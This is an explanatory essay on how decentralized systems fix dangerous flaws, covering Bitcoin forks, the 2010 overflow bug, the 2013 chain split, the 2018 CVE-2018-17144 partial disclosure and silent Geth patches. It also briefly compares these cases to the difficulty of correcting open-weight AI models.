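# Fixing flaws without a central authority in Bitcoin, Ethereum and open-weight AI models

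## How blockchain rules and open-weight models are changed

Bitcoin and Ethereum are digital currencies. Thousands of computers keep their shared records, and no company or public office is in charge. An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When a bank finds a dangerous flaw in its own software, it writes a correction and installs it on the machines it controls. Nobody can install a correction on every computer that runs Bitcoin or Ethereum, or in every copy of an open-weight model, so people have to repair dangerous flaws without a central update.

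Bitcoin is hard to change partly because developers cannot control whether people run a new release. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *A Primer on Bitcoin Governance*, a new version is only data on a website until people choose to download and run it. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project behind the most widely used Bitcoin software, says it releases software "for users' consideration".

### Blocks, nodes and the chain with the most work

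Each block contains a batch of transactions and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the previous block's data that changes if any of that data changes. Anyone who alters an old transaction therefore also has to alter every later block.

A node is a computer that runs the network's software, stores its own copy of the blockchain and checks every new block against the rules. The software is called a client, such as Bitcoin Core or Bitcoin Knots for Bitcoin and Geth for Ethereum. Consensus rules determine whether a block is valid, and all nodes have to agree on them. One such rule forbids spending the same coins twice. Each operator chooses their node's other settings. Manning's *Bitcoin upgrades* contrasts Bitcoin's limit on block weight, a consensus rule, with a node's policy of not passing on transactions that pay tiny fees, which an operator can change without affecting what counts as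 a valid chain.

Miners produce the blocks. A miner repeatedly changes a small field in the block's header and hashes the header until the result falls below a target number. Miners can find such a hash only by trial and error, so a low enough hash is evidence that the miner did computation. The amount of that computation is the miner's hash power. Every 2,016 blocks, the nodes recalculate the target so that the next 2,016 should take two weeks, or ten minutes per block.

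Sometimes two miners find a block at about the same time. Each node usually keeps whichever block reached it first, so for a few minutes the network holds two histories. The next block extends one of them, and nodes on the other side switch over because a node follows the valid chain with the most work behind it. This switch is called a reorganisation. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, the pseudonymous Nakamoto argued that the longest chain is both a record of the order of events and proof that the largest pool of computing power produced it. To rewrite a payment, an attacker would have to redo the work on its block and all later ones while the rest of the network kept adding more, which only someone with a majority of the hash power could do reliably.

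A Bitcoin node follows the valid chain with the most work. It rejects any block that breaks its rules, however much computation went into the block. Miners can choose between transaction histories that nodes accept, but they cannot make a node accept one that its software rejects.

Timón (2015), in *Motivation and deployment of consensus rule changes*, pointed out that the software most of the network runs determines the rules, whatever a description in ordinary language says. Bitcoin developers put this as "the implementation is the specification". A consensus bug is a flaw that makes nodes accept what they should reject, or makes them disagree about what is valid. On Timón's reading, such a bug in the dominant client is in effect one of the rules until people replace the client.

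### Soft forks and hard forks

There are two ways to change a consensus rule, and each excludes different people. Suppose every node enforces a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) per block.

Suppose developers publish a client that lowers the block size limit to 500 kilobytes (KB), the example in CoinDesk's *A Short Guide to Bitcoin Forks*, and only some miners and nodes install it. When an upgraded miner produces a 400 KB block, every node accepts it because it is under both limits. When a miner with the old client produces an 800 KB block, old nodes accept it and upgraded nodes reject it. If the upgraded miners have most of the hash power, their chain soon has more work behind it, the old nodes switch to it, and the 800 KB block drops out of the history. This is a soft fork, and it leaves everyone on one chain, including people who have never heard of the change. If the upgraded miners are in the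 minority, the old nodes stay on the chain with the bigger blocks, the upgraded nodes reject that chain, and the network splits.

Now suppose instead that the new client raises the limit to 2 MB, and an upgraded miner produces a 1.5 MB block. Upgraded nodes accept it, but old nodes reject it and every block built on it, no matter how much work accumulates there. This is a hard fork. If most of the hash power follows the new rules, the old nodes are left on a separate, slower chain. With a fifth of the hash power, for example, that chain produces a block every fifty minutes instead of every ten, and its difficulty target does not adjust for about ten weeks. If most of the hash power follows the old rules, the upgraded nodes switch to the old chain once it has more work, because small blocks are still valid under the new rules. Learn Me Bitcoin's *Hard Fork* explains that the hard fork then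 fails.

Let *V* be the set of blocks valid under the old rules and *V′* the set valid under the new ones. In a soft fork, *V′* is a proper subset of *V*, so some valid blocks become invalid and no invalid block becomes valid. In a hard fork, *V′* contains at least one block not in *V*. *BIP Classification* (Lombrozo, 2015) gives the same definitions in words.

A soft fork disrupts people who don't upgrade less than a hard fork does, but it still affects them. Miners who have not upgraded may spend electricity on blocks that the majority will discard. Old nodes stay on the common chain but can no longer check whether a block obeys the new rule. Their owners therefore have to wait for more blocks on top of a payment to be as safe as before, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Some Changes to Bitcoin Require Consensus*. A hard fork is riskier for the owner of an old node, who may accept payment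 in coins on a chain that everyone else has left. To help prevent this, Bitcoin Core warns its operator when it receives headers showing at least six blocks' more work than the best chain it considers valid, according to the Bitcoin developer guide's chapter *Block Chain*. The operator still has to install the new version.

Bitcoin node operators are slow to upgrade. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, by Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden, puts the median time at about 40 weeks and finds that it has grown longer in recent years. A hard fork that waits for nearly everyone to upgrade therefore takes a long time, which is a large part of why Bitcoin developers prefer soft forks.

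If a flaw lets nodes accept something they should reject, such as coins created from nothing, the fix is a tighter rule. This is a soft fork, which can take effect once a majority of the hash power enforces it, and other operators can upgrade later. A flaw that makes one version of the client reject blocks that another accepts is harder to fix, because the network has already split and one side has to abandon its chain.

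In Bitcoin's first two years, Nakamoto started soft forks by releasing a client that enforced the tighter rule at once. Later, developers either set a date or block number in advance, called a flag day, or waited for enough miners to signal that they were ready to enforce the change by marking their blocks (the share of marked blocks required has varied). For an emergency hard fork, Timón thought there might be no time to consult miners, so developers would have to choose a block number in the near future and hope that people upgraded before the chain reached it. He also suggested putting such changes into an ordinary release long before anyone needed them.

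### Three meanings of "fork"

Soft and hard forks are changes to a blockchain's rules. "Fork" can also mean a chain split, in which groups of nodes follow different histories, or a code fork, a separate project started by copying another project's source code. People in the field often mix these meanings, which matters because each kind of fork can happen without the others.

A rule change, even a hard fork, does not split the chain if everyone upgrades in time. The chain can also split without a rule change, as when two miners find a block at the same time. A code fork, which copies the software, may neither change the rules nor split the chain. Bitcoin Knots began as a copy of Bitcoin Core and runs on the same network, while Litecoin copied the code to start a currency with its own chain. Anyone can copy free software without permission from its original developers.

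Sometimes all three happen together. In 2017 supporters of larger blocks took a modified copy of the Bitcoin software, raised the limit on block size and followed their own chain from then on, creating a new currency, Bitcoin Cash. Two years earlier, Timón had called this type of event a "schism" hard fork, in which users knowingly enforce different rules and one currency becomes two.

### Who can do what

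Lopp's *Who Controls Bitcoin Core?* explains that anyone may propose a change to Bitcoin Core's code. Other developers review it, and one of a small number of maintainers signs it into the main version with a cryptographic key. Timón held that no maintainer has special power over the consensus rules. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues agree that maintainers cannot impose a change, but they add that maintainers nearly have a veto, because moving people to a different client is so hard.

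Miners decide which transactions go into a block and which chain to extend. Most of them have handed part of this over to mining pools, services that combine the hash power of many miners and share out the income. The pool assembles the block and does the signalling, while the miner contributes computation, so a handful of pools run the software that matters for rule changes. Pools have only a weak hold on miners, who can point their machines at another pool if they are paying attention and dislike a decision. Signalling doesn't prove that a pool has upgraded, since it only requires marking blocks.

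Since 2022, Ethereum's validators have taken turns proposing blocks and have voted on which chain to follow. Each validator deposits ether, Ethereum's currency, as a stake that it can lose for misbehaviour. Votes are weighted by stake, and enough votes make a block final. This voting has replaced computational work as the way to choose between valid histories, but each node still checks every block for itself.

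Node operators choose which software to run, but their influence is very uneven. A hobbyist's node that rejects a block has little effect on anyone else, but a large exchange that rejects it makes the coins on that chain harder to sell, and miners need to sell coins to pay for electricity. When a chain split creates two coins, exchanges also decide which one trades under the old name and ticker symbol. Investment funds have reserved a similar choice. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues quote the prospectus of BlackRock's Bitcoin fund, which lets the fund's sponsor decide which of several incompatible networks is Bitcoin. They concede that no one knows how a sponsor would use that discretion in a real dispute.

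### Improvement proposals

Bitcoin and Ethereum both have a formal way of writing changes down. A Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP, is a numbered public design document that anyone may submit. *Updated BIP Process* (Murch, 2025) sets out the current procedure, which replaced rules from 2016. A proposal begins as a Draft and becomes Complete when its authors recommend it for adoption. It is then Deployed once there is evidence of active use, or Closed when work or use has stopped. Editors assign the numbers. The older rules also asked them to judge technical soundness, which led to delays and accusations of gatekeeping, according to Blockspace's *Bitcoin’s BIP process gets first overhaul in 9 years*. Editors now check mainly that a proposal is on topic, properly prepared and more than a bare idea, and they do not assess whether anyone is likely to adopt it. Having a number does not mean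 a proposal has been approved, and Murch states that no formal or informal body decides which BIPs Bitcoin adopts.

The new procedure, BIP 3, also had to be adopted without a central authority to declare it accepted. A change to the BIP process needs "rough consensus", which Murch defines as at least a month of open discussion on the developers' mailing list, with meaningful engagement and no substantiated objection left unanswered. In *Follow-up regarding Motion to Activate BIP 3*, posted to the Bitcoin Development Mailing List, Murch reported that support clearly outweighed opposition, accepted a critic's point that the author should not judge whether there was rough consensus, and asked other participants whether they saw it.

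Ethereum modelled its Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs) on Bitcoin's equivalent. The public EIP registry lists 1,175 proposals for technical standards, of which 457 are "core" proposals, mostly changes to consensus rules. The main difference from Bitcoin is that several independent teams write Ethereum clients, and a core proposal cannot become final until clients implement it. The teams therefore hold regular AllCoreDevs calls to discuss the technical merits of proposals, learn what the others intend to implement and schedule upgrades. Becze and Jameson (2015) warn in *EIP Purpose and Guidelines*, which Ethereum contributors keep up to date, that neither the calls nor the proposals were meant for contentious non-technical questions. Such questions end up there anyway because there is nowhere else to take them, and the client developers have to guess what the community wants.

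Neither procedure suits an emergency. The final review of an EIP alone typically lasts 14 days, and the whole process is public, so an attacker could learn of a flaw and exploit it before it is fixed. BIP 50 concerns an emergency, the accidental chain split of March 2013, but it is a report written afterwards.

### Open-weight models

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. If these developers find a flaw, they can replace the weights or put a filter in front of them, and every customer's next request goes to the corrected system. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy the files, run the model offline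 and pass the files on, and the developer generally has no list of who has done so.

People also change the weights. They fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at summarising contracts. They merge the weights of several models, or compress a model by storing each number less precisely so that it fits on a laptop. Others can modify the resulting models further. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from work after the initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. When the weights are open, outsiders can do some of that work. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but the old files and everything people have made from them still work as before. The owner of a Bitcoin node who ignores a hard fork eventually finds that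 their record of payments no longer matches anyone else's. A model works without matching other copies, so someone can run a flawed one for years without such a warning.

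## Ending an emergency in Bitcoin, 2010 and 2013

In August 2010 and again in March 2013, Bitcoin's miners abandoned hours' worth of blocks to bring the network back onto one chain. In 2010 they installed a soft fork that Nakamoto had written the same day. In 2013 they went back to an older version of the client, and one mining pool was large enough that its switch gave the older version's chain most of the mining power.

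### The 184 billion bitcoins of August 2010

On 15 August 2010, a miner produced a block containing a transaction that paid about 92.2 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses, although Bitcoin's rules limit the total supply to 21 million. In *overflow bug SERIOUS*, the Bitcoin forum user lfm posted the two amounts as the software stored them, and these values show how the transaction was accepted.

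The client counted in hundred-millionths of a bitcoin and stored each amount as a signed 64-bit integer, which can be no larger than 2⁶³ − 1. A sum above that limit wraps round and becomes negative. Each of the two outputs was 2⁶³ − 500,000 units, a positive number just inside the range, so it passed the check for negative amounts. Together they came to

2 × (2⁶³ − 500,000) = 2⁶⁴ − 1,000,000.

A signed 64-bit integer stores this as −1,000,000 units, or −0.01 bitcoin. The transaction spent 0.5 bitcoin, so nodes calculated that it paid out less than it took in. The miner could claim the difference as a fee, which included 0.01 bitcoin that had not existed before, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*.

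According to Bitcoin Institute's *The day 184 billion BTC was minted*, Jeff Garzik, a developer, raised the alarm on the forum at 18:08 UTC, and Nakamoto announced a corrected client, version 0.3.10, at 23:48. In between, another developer, Gavin Andresen, posted a rough patch, Nakamoto posted a more careful draft, and Andresen replied that it looked good. The new version rejected any transaction with a single output, or a total across its outputs, above 21 million bitcoins. This only tightened the rules, so it was a soft fork.

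Nodes had already stored the bad block and others on top of it, and version 0.3.10 could not discard them automatically. Nakamoto explained the next day that there had not been time to write that code carefully enough. Operators had to shut down their nodes, delete the block files by hand and download the chain again, or start from an older copy that a user called knightmb kept on a web server. Patched nodes stopped at the last good block, and those that mined built a second chain from there. Nakamoto asked everyone else to stop mining, because each block they added to the bad chain put the good chain further behind. One user in lfm's thread thought the community was already too big and scattered for quick voluntary action.

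Two or three hours after the release, more than half of the nodes connected to Nakamoto's node were running it. Someone suggested that patched nodes refuse connections from older ones. Another user objected that old nodes had to stay connected so that they could switch once the corrected chain was longer. The corrected chain took the lead at about block 74,691, around 09:00 UTC on 16 August, and the old nodes switched to it automatically. The 184 billion bitcoins disappeared, as did the mining rewards on the abandoned chain, which were too new for anyone to have spent. Ordinary payments reappeared on the corrected chain. Owners of old nodes still had to upgrade, because those nodes held the overflow transaction in memory and kept trying to add it to new blocks.

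According to Bitcoin Institute, only Garzik, Andresen and Nakamoto were involved between the flaw's discovery and the patch's release, and Nakamoto alone decided what to publish. Thousands of operators could in principle have refused the patch, but there was no alternative patch and most of them trusted its author. Bitcoin Institute argues that nobody could repeat such a fast release because no later developer had Nakamoto's authority.

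People who did not read the forum were hard to reach. Later that month Nakamoto, posting as satoshi, announced a remedy in *Development of alert system*. Nodes would pass warnings to one another, and clients would display any signed with a private key that, Nakamoto wrote, "only I have". An alert would also disable the commands that automated websites used to send bitcoins or check for payments. One user asked whether a government could arrest Nakamoto, take the key and shut down the network. Garzik accepted a remote warning but objected to a remote kill switch. Nakamoto let alerts disable the commands by default, with an option to turn this off. Developers later removed this feature and kept the warnings.

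### How a database limit became a consensus rule

Until version 0.8, Bitcoin's client stored its records in a database called Berkeley DB. Before changing a record, a program using Berkeley DB locks the part of the database that holds it, so that two changes cannot conflict. Developers have to set the maximum number of locks in advance, and Bitcoin's developers had chosen 10,000. If a block needed more, the database failed and the node rejected the block.

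Andresen (2013) acknowledged in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, the report that became BIP 50, that this had become a rule about blocks, though no one had intended it as one. The rule was also inconsistent, because the number of locks depended on how a node's database file was arranged on disk. One node could therefore accept a block that another node running the same version rejected.

Developers had tried maximum-size blocks on a test network without trouble. But the number of locks depends mainly on how many earlier transactions a block touches, and a smaller block can touch more of them than a larger one. Most miners had also been making blocks of no more than 500,000 bytes, the client's default limit. Version 0.7 let miners raise that limit, and in the week before the split people had been encouraging them to raise it.

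Version 0.8 replaced Berkeley DB with LevelDB, a faster database without the lock limit. Bitcoin's developers made the change so that nodes could catch up with the chain faster, and didn't notice that it loosened a consensus rule. On 11 March 2013 a miner running 0.8 produced block 225,430, which affected more than 5,000 earlier transactions and needed two locks for each. Nodes running 0.8 accepted the block, but many older nodes rejected it and continued from the previous one.

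### Why the majority had to turn back

Andresen estimated that about 60% of the hash power was on 0.8, which had the longer chain and was the newer, better software. But 0.8 was an accidental hard fork, because it accepted every block that 0.7 accepted plus some that 0.7 rejected. If hash power shifted and the 0.7 chain became longer, nodes running 0.8 would switch to it, whereas nodes running 0.7 would reject the 0.8 chain however long it grew.

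If most miners stayed on 0.8, the older nodes would keep rejecting its chain, and the split would last until all their owners upgraded. If most miners went back to 0.7, the old chain would eventually have more work behind it. The 0.8 nodes accepted all its blocks, so they would then switch to it automatically. Only miners would have to act, and they would lose the blocks they had found on the 0.8 chain since the split.

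Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan annotated the developers' public chat log in Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*. The developers took less than an hour to reach this conclusion and act on it. Times below are in UTC, one hour ahead of those in his transcript.

At about 23:30 a miner and a Dutch exchange operator reported that their clients were behaving strangely. Pieter Wuille, a Bitcoin developer, helped them look for what everyone assumed was a local fault. By midnight several public websites that track the chain were stuck as well. At 00:06 another developer, Luke Dashjr, suggested that an "accidental hardfork" had occurred. Five minutes later Mark Karpelès, who ran Mt. Gox, stopped the exchange from importing new blocks, and Dashjr began contacting mining pool operators.

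At 00:18 Wuille's email to the developers' mailing list, *Warning* (2013), recommended upgrading to 0.8 or raising the lock limit. In the chat, Andresen also leaned towards the longer chain, since the "first rule of bitcoin" was that the majority of hash power wins. Dashjr replied that all versions would accept the older chain. He saw the choice as losing six blocks or having a hard fork for no benefit. The operator of BTC Guild, a large pool mining on 0.8, warned that they would lose more than six blocks. By 00:26 Wuille had changed his mind because merchants with old clients would be vulnerable even with 90% of mining power on 0.8.

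Delay was making the downgrade harder. Nodes running 0.7 had detected a longer chain that they could not accept, and were warning their owners that they might need to upgrade. At 00:39 a user joined the chat and said they had just upgraded. One pool's operator was about to board a plane, and another had to take children to school.

At 00:43 BTC Guild's operator offered to return the majority of hash power to 0.7 "single handedly" and asked for confirmation. Wuille agreed but wanted consensus first. Garzik and Andresen approved within two minutes. Andresen had been worried that another large block might trigger the same failure, but with most of the hash power on 0.7, miners would soon have built a longer chain without that block. BTC Guild began moving its servers shortly after 00:50. Wuille sent corrected advice to the mailing list at 01:01, and at 01:07 Andresen was preparing an alert to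 clients running 0.8.0: "URGENT: chain fork, stop mining on version 0.8".

Narayanan estimates that BTC Guild had 20% to 30% of all hash power, and that roughly two thirds of the total was on 0.8 before the switch. Andresen puts the share on 0.8 at 60%. On these figures, BTC Guild's move left the old chain with between 53% and 70% of the hash power. This was enough for the old chain to win eventually, but it still had to catch up. If the whole network finds a block every ten minutes and the old chain has a fraction *p* of the hash power, its gap of *L* blocks shrinks by an average of 2*p* − 1 blocks every ten minutes. Closing the gap therefore takes about *L*/(2*p* − 1) ten-minute intervals. A gap of 13 blocks takes about 22 hours to close at *p* = 0.55 and under four hours at *p* = 0.8, so the length of the delay depended heavily on how many other miners followed BTC Guild.

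The old chain caught up because enough miners, including the pool Slush, switched to it. Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) that the 0.8 chain's lead peaked at 13 blocks. The old chain then gained 16 blocks while the 0.8 chain gained three, and at 06:19 they were level at block 225,454. After that, nearly all the remaining miners left the 0.8 chain. Ordinary users did not need to do anything, according to the public notice on bitcoin.org, *11/12 March 2013 Chain Fork Information* (2013), because their software would find the right chain whichever version they ran.

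Miners lost about $26,000 in rewards from 24 abandoned blocks, at 25 bitcoins per block. The price of bitcoin fell by about a quarter and soon recovered most of the loss. Several large merchants and exchanges had suspended deposits, but the payment company OKPay lost about $10,000 to a double spend, in which someone spends the same coins twice. Miners on the 0.8 chain confirmed the payment to OKPay, while miners on the old chain confirmed a conflicting payment of the same coins. The person responsible was testing whether a double spend was possible and published the details.

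The downgrade probably helped the double spend succeed. Nodes keep a list of transactions waiting to enter a block, and normally refuse a second transaction that spends the same coins. Andresen thought pools had most likely lost this list when they restarted with version 0.7. They would then have had no record of the payment to OKPay when the conflicting transaction arrived.

### The clean-up until August 2013

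The network could not stay on 0.7 permanently. The lock limit varied from node to node, so even a network made up entirely of 0.7 nodes could have split. Old nodes also needed locks to carry out a reorganisation, so they might have failed to follow a valid one.

Developers therefore released version 0.8.1, which for two months rejected blocks likely to need more than 10,000 locks and made no blocks larger than 500,000 bytes. This kept 0.8 nodes compatible with the old ones while people prepared. They also published a patch that imposed the same temporary rules on older versions and raised their lock limit to 537,000. Operators who could not upgrade could raise the limit in a configuration file. In *0.8.1 ideas* (2013), a mailing-list discussion two days after the split, the developer Gregory Maxwell begged others not to mix the repair with controversial changes.

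The deadline to upgrade was 15 May, and CoinDesk reminded miners and merchants that morning in *Today is D-day for bitcoin miner upgrades* (2013). Developers had also sent alerts to old clients in March and on 9 May. Nothing broke on the day of the deadline, because the expiry of the temporary limit only allowed bigger blocks, and a miner still had to produce one. On 16 August, the main network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, and those nodes dropped off. This completed the hard fork that version 0.8 had accidentally started five months earlier.

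In the mailing-list discussion that Wuille had started, Michael Gronager concluded from the episode that miners should be the first to install an upgrade that adds reasons to reject a block, and the last to install one that removes any, so that everyone else can already accept the blocks they might produce. Maxwell asked what to do when nobody knows that an upgrade changes the rules. Gronager suggested that miners connect to the network only through a node running the previous version. Such a node would have refused to pass on block 225,430, so the miner would have lost one block without splitting the network.

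### Would Bitcoin have recovered anyway?

Narayanan concluded that centralized decision-making had resolved the crisis. The obvious response was to upgrade, which the software also recommended. Miners accepted the opposite advice, to downgrade, because they trusted a small group of developers, who already had a chat channel where everyone knew to meet. A few people could send an alert to every client. BTC Guild could also shift the majority of mining power to the old chain alone, so it knew that its work there would not be wasted. Thousands of small miners would each have had reason to wait for others to move, and within a few hours so many might have upgraded that no single pool could have reversed the trend.

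Narayanan's explanation works even if BTC Guild acted in its own interest. Its operator complained of losing a lot of money to 0.8, but if the old chain was going to win anyway, moving early reduced the loss. In Narayanan's account, the developers mattered because they made it credible that the old chain would win, and people agreed easily because there was one technically correct answer, unlike in the later dispute over block size.

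Buterin disagreed that the danger had been so great. In his report, he called the split one of the closest moments Bitcoin had come to failing, but not a "life-critical threat". He argued that if the developers had done nothing, Bitcoin would have carried on, and only people on 0.7 would have had the inconvenience of upgrading. Mike Hearn, another developer, made a similar argument on the mailing list. He thought that the real problem was that people had upgraded too slowly, and that if more miners, merchants and exchanges had already been on 0.8, it would have made more sense to go forward and accept the loss of the older clients.

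Narayanan answered that many miners leave their machines unattended or use customised software, so the split would have lasted for days. Exchanges that were slow to react could have suffered large double spends, and thieves would have had time to work out how to double-spend reliably. He also thought it possible but not likely that the old chain would have survived indefinitely. An attacker who wanted to damage Bitcoin could have paid to keep it going. Miners who had waited a week to upgrade might have stayed on the old chain to keep that week's income, especially since a miner's share of the rewards would be ten times as large on a chain with a tenth of the hash power.

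The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because a machine finds blocks at the same rate on either chain until the difficulty target changes. The next adjustment was 362 blocks away, and a chain with a tenth of the other's hash power would have needed about four weeks to reach it. Until then, miners would have earned no more coins on the old chain than on the new one, and the old chain's coins would probably have been worth much less. Even the adjustment would have made up only part of the difference in hash power.

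The double spends are a better argument for acting quickly. One succeeded within hours, while developers were contacting merchants and after many merchants had stopped taking deposits. Buterin was probably right about where the network would have ended up, since everyone eventually had to abandon the old rule. But the owners of old nodes had months of notice before that happened in August, whereas they would have had none in March.

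### Why Bitcoin gave up its alert key

The alert system had helped in 2013, but three years later Bitcoin's developers removed it. Maxwell (2016) gave several reasons in *Completing the retirement of the alert system*. People kept mistaking the system for a means of governing Bitcoin. One developer had wanted to use it to control fees, and an employee of the company Bloq had wanted "the developers" to change the mining difficulty with it. The people who could send alerts also shared a single key, so nobody could tell which of them had signed an alert, and one could have sent a false message to damage another's reputation. The developers also couldn't take the key back from someone who left.

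There was also good reason to think outsiders had the key. A developer had given a copy to Mt. Gox. Attackers later broke into the exchange's systems, and the Japanese police seized equipment belonging to its chief executive. Thieves or officials could therefore have held a key that nodes treated as authoritative, much as forum users had feared in 2010.

Deleting the alert code from new releases did not protect nodes that still ran old ones. Developers therefore created a final alert meant to override all others and display only a fixed message that the alert key was compromised. They then planned to publish the private key. Bishop (2018) explained in *Alert key disclosure* that a signature would carry no authority once anyone could sign an alert.

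Bishop did not publish the key until July 2018. While preparing for its release, developers found that anyone with the key could crash old nodes by flooding their memory with alerts, and that the final alert did not fully prevent this. Several other currencies had copied the key along with Bitcoin's code, so the developers delayed publication to warn those currencies' developers. By the time Bishop released the key, fewer than 4% of Bitcoin nodes were still vulnerable.

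Bitcoin Core kept its automatic warning about a longer invalid chain, but in March 2013 that kind of warning wrongly suggested upgrading. Developers who need to correct such a warning now have to reach operators through mailing lists, news sites and personal contacts.

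## Releasing a patch without revealing the flaw

In 2010 and 2013 Bitcoin's developers could discuss the flaws openly because the blocks that had exposed them were already on the chain. More often, a developer or researcher notices a dangerous flaw before anyone has exploited it. Developers then have to publish the fix before anyone can install it. Because the source code is public, an attacker can compare the new version with the old one and work out the flaw from the lines that changed. The attacker can then target any node whose owner hasn't upgraded.

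Developers can choose how much to say about a fix. An urgent warning makes people upgrade sooner, but attackers also learn from it that the new version is worth studying. A covert patch, which developers include in an ordinary release without comment, attracts fewer attackers but gives operators no reason to hurry. Bitcoin Core's developers took a middle course in September 2018, urgently warning everyone about a flaw but describing only the less harmful of its two effects.

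### The check that Bitcoin Core dropped

A Bitcoin transaction has inputs, which point to amounts the sender received earlier, and outputs, which assign the money to new owners. No transaction may list the same input twice. Otherwise someone who had received 100 bitcoins could list them twice and pay themselves 200.

Bitcoin's developers added an explicit check for duplicate inputs in 2012. The check was slow, and in version 0.14, released in 2017, they skipped it when a node first examined a new block, because a later step seemed to cover the same case. That step contained only an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if something supposedly impossible happens. A block with a duplicate input would therefore shut down any 0.14 node that received it.

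Version 0.15 made the flaw much worse, as Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) explains. While redesigning how nodes track unspent money, developers subtly changed the assertion so that it tested only whether the node had a record of the money, not whether the money was still unspent. If the money came from an earlier block, the node still had a record, marked as spent, so it accepted the second spend, which allowed a miner to create bitcoins. If the money came from the same block, the node crashed as before.

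Only miners could exploit the flaw. Nodes still checked individual transactions for duplicate inputs before passing them on, so an attacker had to put such a transaction directly into a block.

### Three days in September 2018

At 14:57 UTC on 17 September, someone privately reported the crash to three Bitcoin Core developers and to developers of Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin Unlimited, two Bitcoin Cash clients with the same flaw. Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, identifies the reporter as the developer Awemany. Maxwell passed the report to four colleagues. At 17:47 one of them, Matt Corallo, realised that a miner could also use the flaw to create money.

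The same small correction fixed both problems. The developers decided to publish it at once as a fix for the crash and keep quiet about the inflation risk until more people had upgraded. At 19:29 Maxwell timestamped the hash of a test that demonstrated the inflation. The hash revealed nothing about the test, but Maxwell could later publish the test to prove that the developers had known about the inflation risk by then.

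Corallo had meanwhile been trying to reach the head of the mining pool Slush. They spoke at 20:30, and Corallo gave the pool the patch but told it only about the crash. Slush confirmed 18 minutes later that it had upgraded. Two other developers, John Newbery and James O'Beirne, helped to alert companies. The patch became public at 21:57, seven hours after the report, with a test that reproduced the crash. Bitcoin ABC published its own patch a minute later. At 22:07 an advisory went out to a group including members of Bitcoin Optech, which helps companies adopt new Bitcoin technology.

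Most operators do not compile their own software, so they had to wait for ready-to-run files of version 0.16.3. These were available at 20:44 on 18 September, almost 30 hours after the report. An hour later, the Bitcointalk forum and Reddit were showing banners telling people to upgrade. In *Bitcoin Core update notice*, Wuille (2018) urged "all network participants" to install the new version but did not describe the flaw.

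On 20 September someone described the full impact on a public forum. They soon withdrew the post, but others were already repeating the claim. At 19:50 that day David Jaenson, who had found the inflation risk independently, reported it to Bitcoin Core. According to Bitcoin Optech, several developers had already worked it out from the patch. Bitcoin Core published a full account the same day. Jaenson's report came 70 hours after the patch became public, and 47 hours after most operators could first install it.

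At that point, Bitcoin Core believed that over half of the hash power had upgraded, but it gave no figure for nodes. Nobody exploited the flaw on the main network, and Bitcoin Optech reports that an overwhelming majority of nodes later upgraded.

Somebody exploited the flaw on Bitcoin's test network, where the coins have no value. Nodes running 0.14 crashed, and nodes running 0.15.0 to 0.16.2 accepted the counterfeit coins. When miners built a longer valid chain, the nodes that had accepted the coins tried to switch to it but could not fully undo the double spend. They stayed stuck until their owners repaired them by hand. In 2010 old nodes had moved to the corrected chain automatically, but in 2018 a patched majority of miners could not have brought the unpatched nodes back that way. An exchange that accepted a block with counterfeit coins on the main network would have stayed on the wrong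 chain until somebody there noticed.

### Should the developers have mentioned the inflation risk?

Bitcoin Core made the partial disclosure to encourage people to upgrade quickly. A miner who wanted to crash other nodes had to give up a block reward of 12.5 bitcoins and gained nothing directly. With the inflation flaw, a miner could have doubled as many bitcoins as they could gather and tried to sell them before anyone noticed. Announcing the inflation flaw while hardly anyone had upgraded would have given every miner a motive to attack. Full disclosure also wouldn't have changed the advice to operators, which was to install 0.16.3 immediately.

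But people decide how soon to follow such advice based on what they think will happen if they don't. An exchange that expected nothing worse than a crash might wait for a quiet evening to upgrade, since a crashed node does not credit anyone with false deposits. If it knew about the inflation risk, it might stop taking deposits until it had upgraded. The developers withheld that risk, the fact that mattered most to the decision, even from the pool they asked to upgrade first.

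The secret was not well hidden either, because the patch restored a check for duplicate inputs, and anyone reading it would naturally ask what duplicate inputs had made possible. Awemany had come close to the answer. *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (Maxwell, 2018) continued on the mailing list an exchange with Andrea Suisani of Bitcoin Unlimited. According to that exchange, the original report said that the assertion "seems" to prevent inflation. Suisani guessed that Awemany had been exploring a way to create coins and had decided to report the crash first. Maxwell asked whether Awemany had known about the inflation risk or had reported before working it out. If Awemany already suspected the risk, keeping it secret never depended on the developers alone.

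The partial disclosure still seems justified, mainly because it lasted only a short time. The fix was complete, the warning was true and urgent, and the miners who mattered most had two or three days to install the fix. A description that stayed incomplete would be much harder to defend, yet *CVE-2018-17144* in Alpine Linux's vulnerability tracker still describes only a crash. Anyone who uses it to decide whether an old copy of the code is safe will underestimate the danger.

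### Two fixes in Geth

Within about a year, Ethereum's developers fixed one flaw silently and gave advance warning of the fix for another. Both flaws were in Geth, the software most Ethereum nodes ran.

In July 2020 the Geth team learned of a mistake in how the client handled memory. Ethereum runs small programs called contracts, and every node has to compute the same result from them. A contract could store a value X, copy it with a built-in function, overwrite the original with Y and then read the copy. Geth returned Y instead of X, because it had kept a reference to the original memory rather than copying it. A contract written to do this would split Geth nodes from nodes running other clients. The team fixed the mistake in version 1.9.17 that month and did not announce it.

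On 11 November 2020 a transaction triggered the flaw. Most miners had routinely installed 1.9.17 or a later version, so the valid chain continued. Nodes running older versions stopped following it, including those of Infura, a company that connects many wallets and exchanges to Ethereum. Services that depended on Infura stopped working properly, and the exchange Binance paused withdrawals. Infura had had nearly four months to upgrade but could not have known that this upgrade was urgent.

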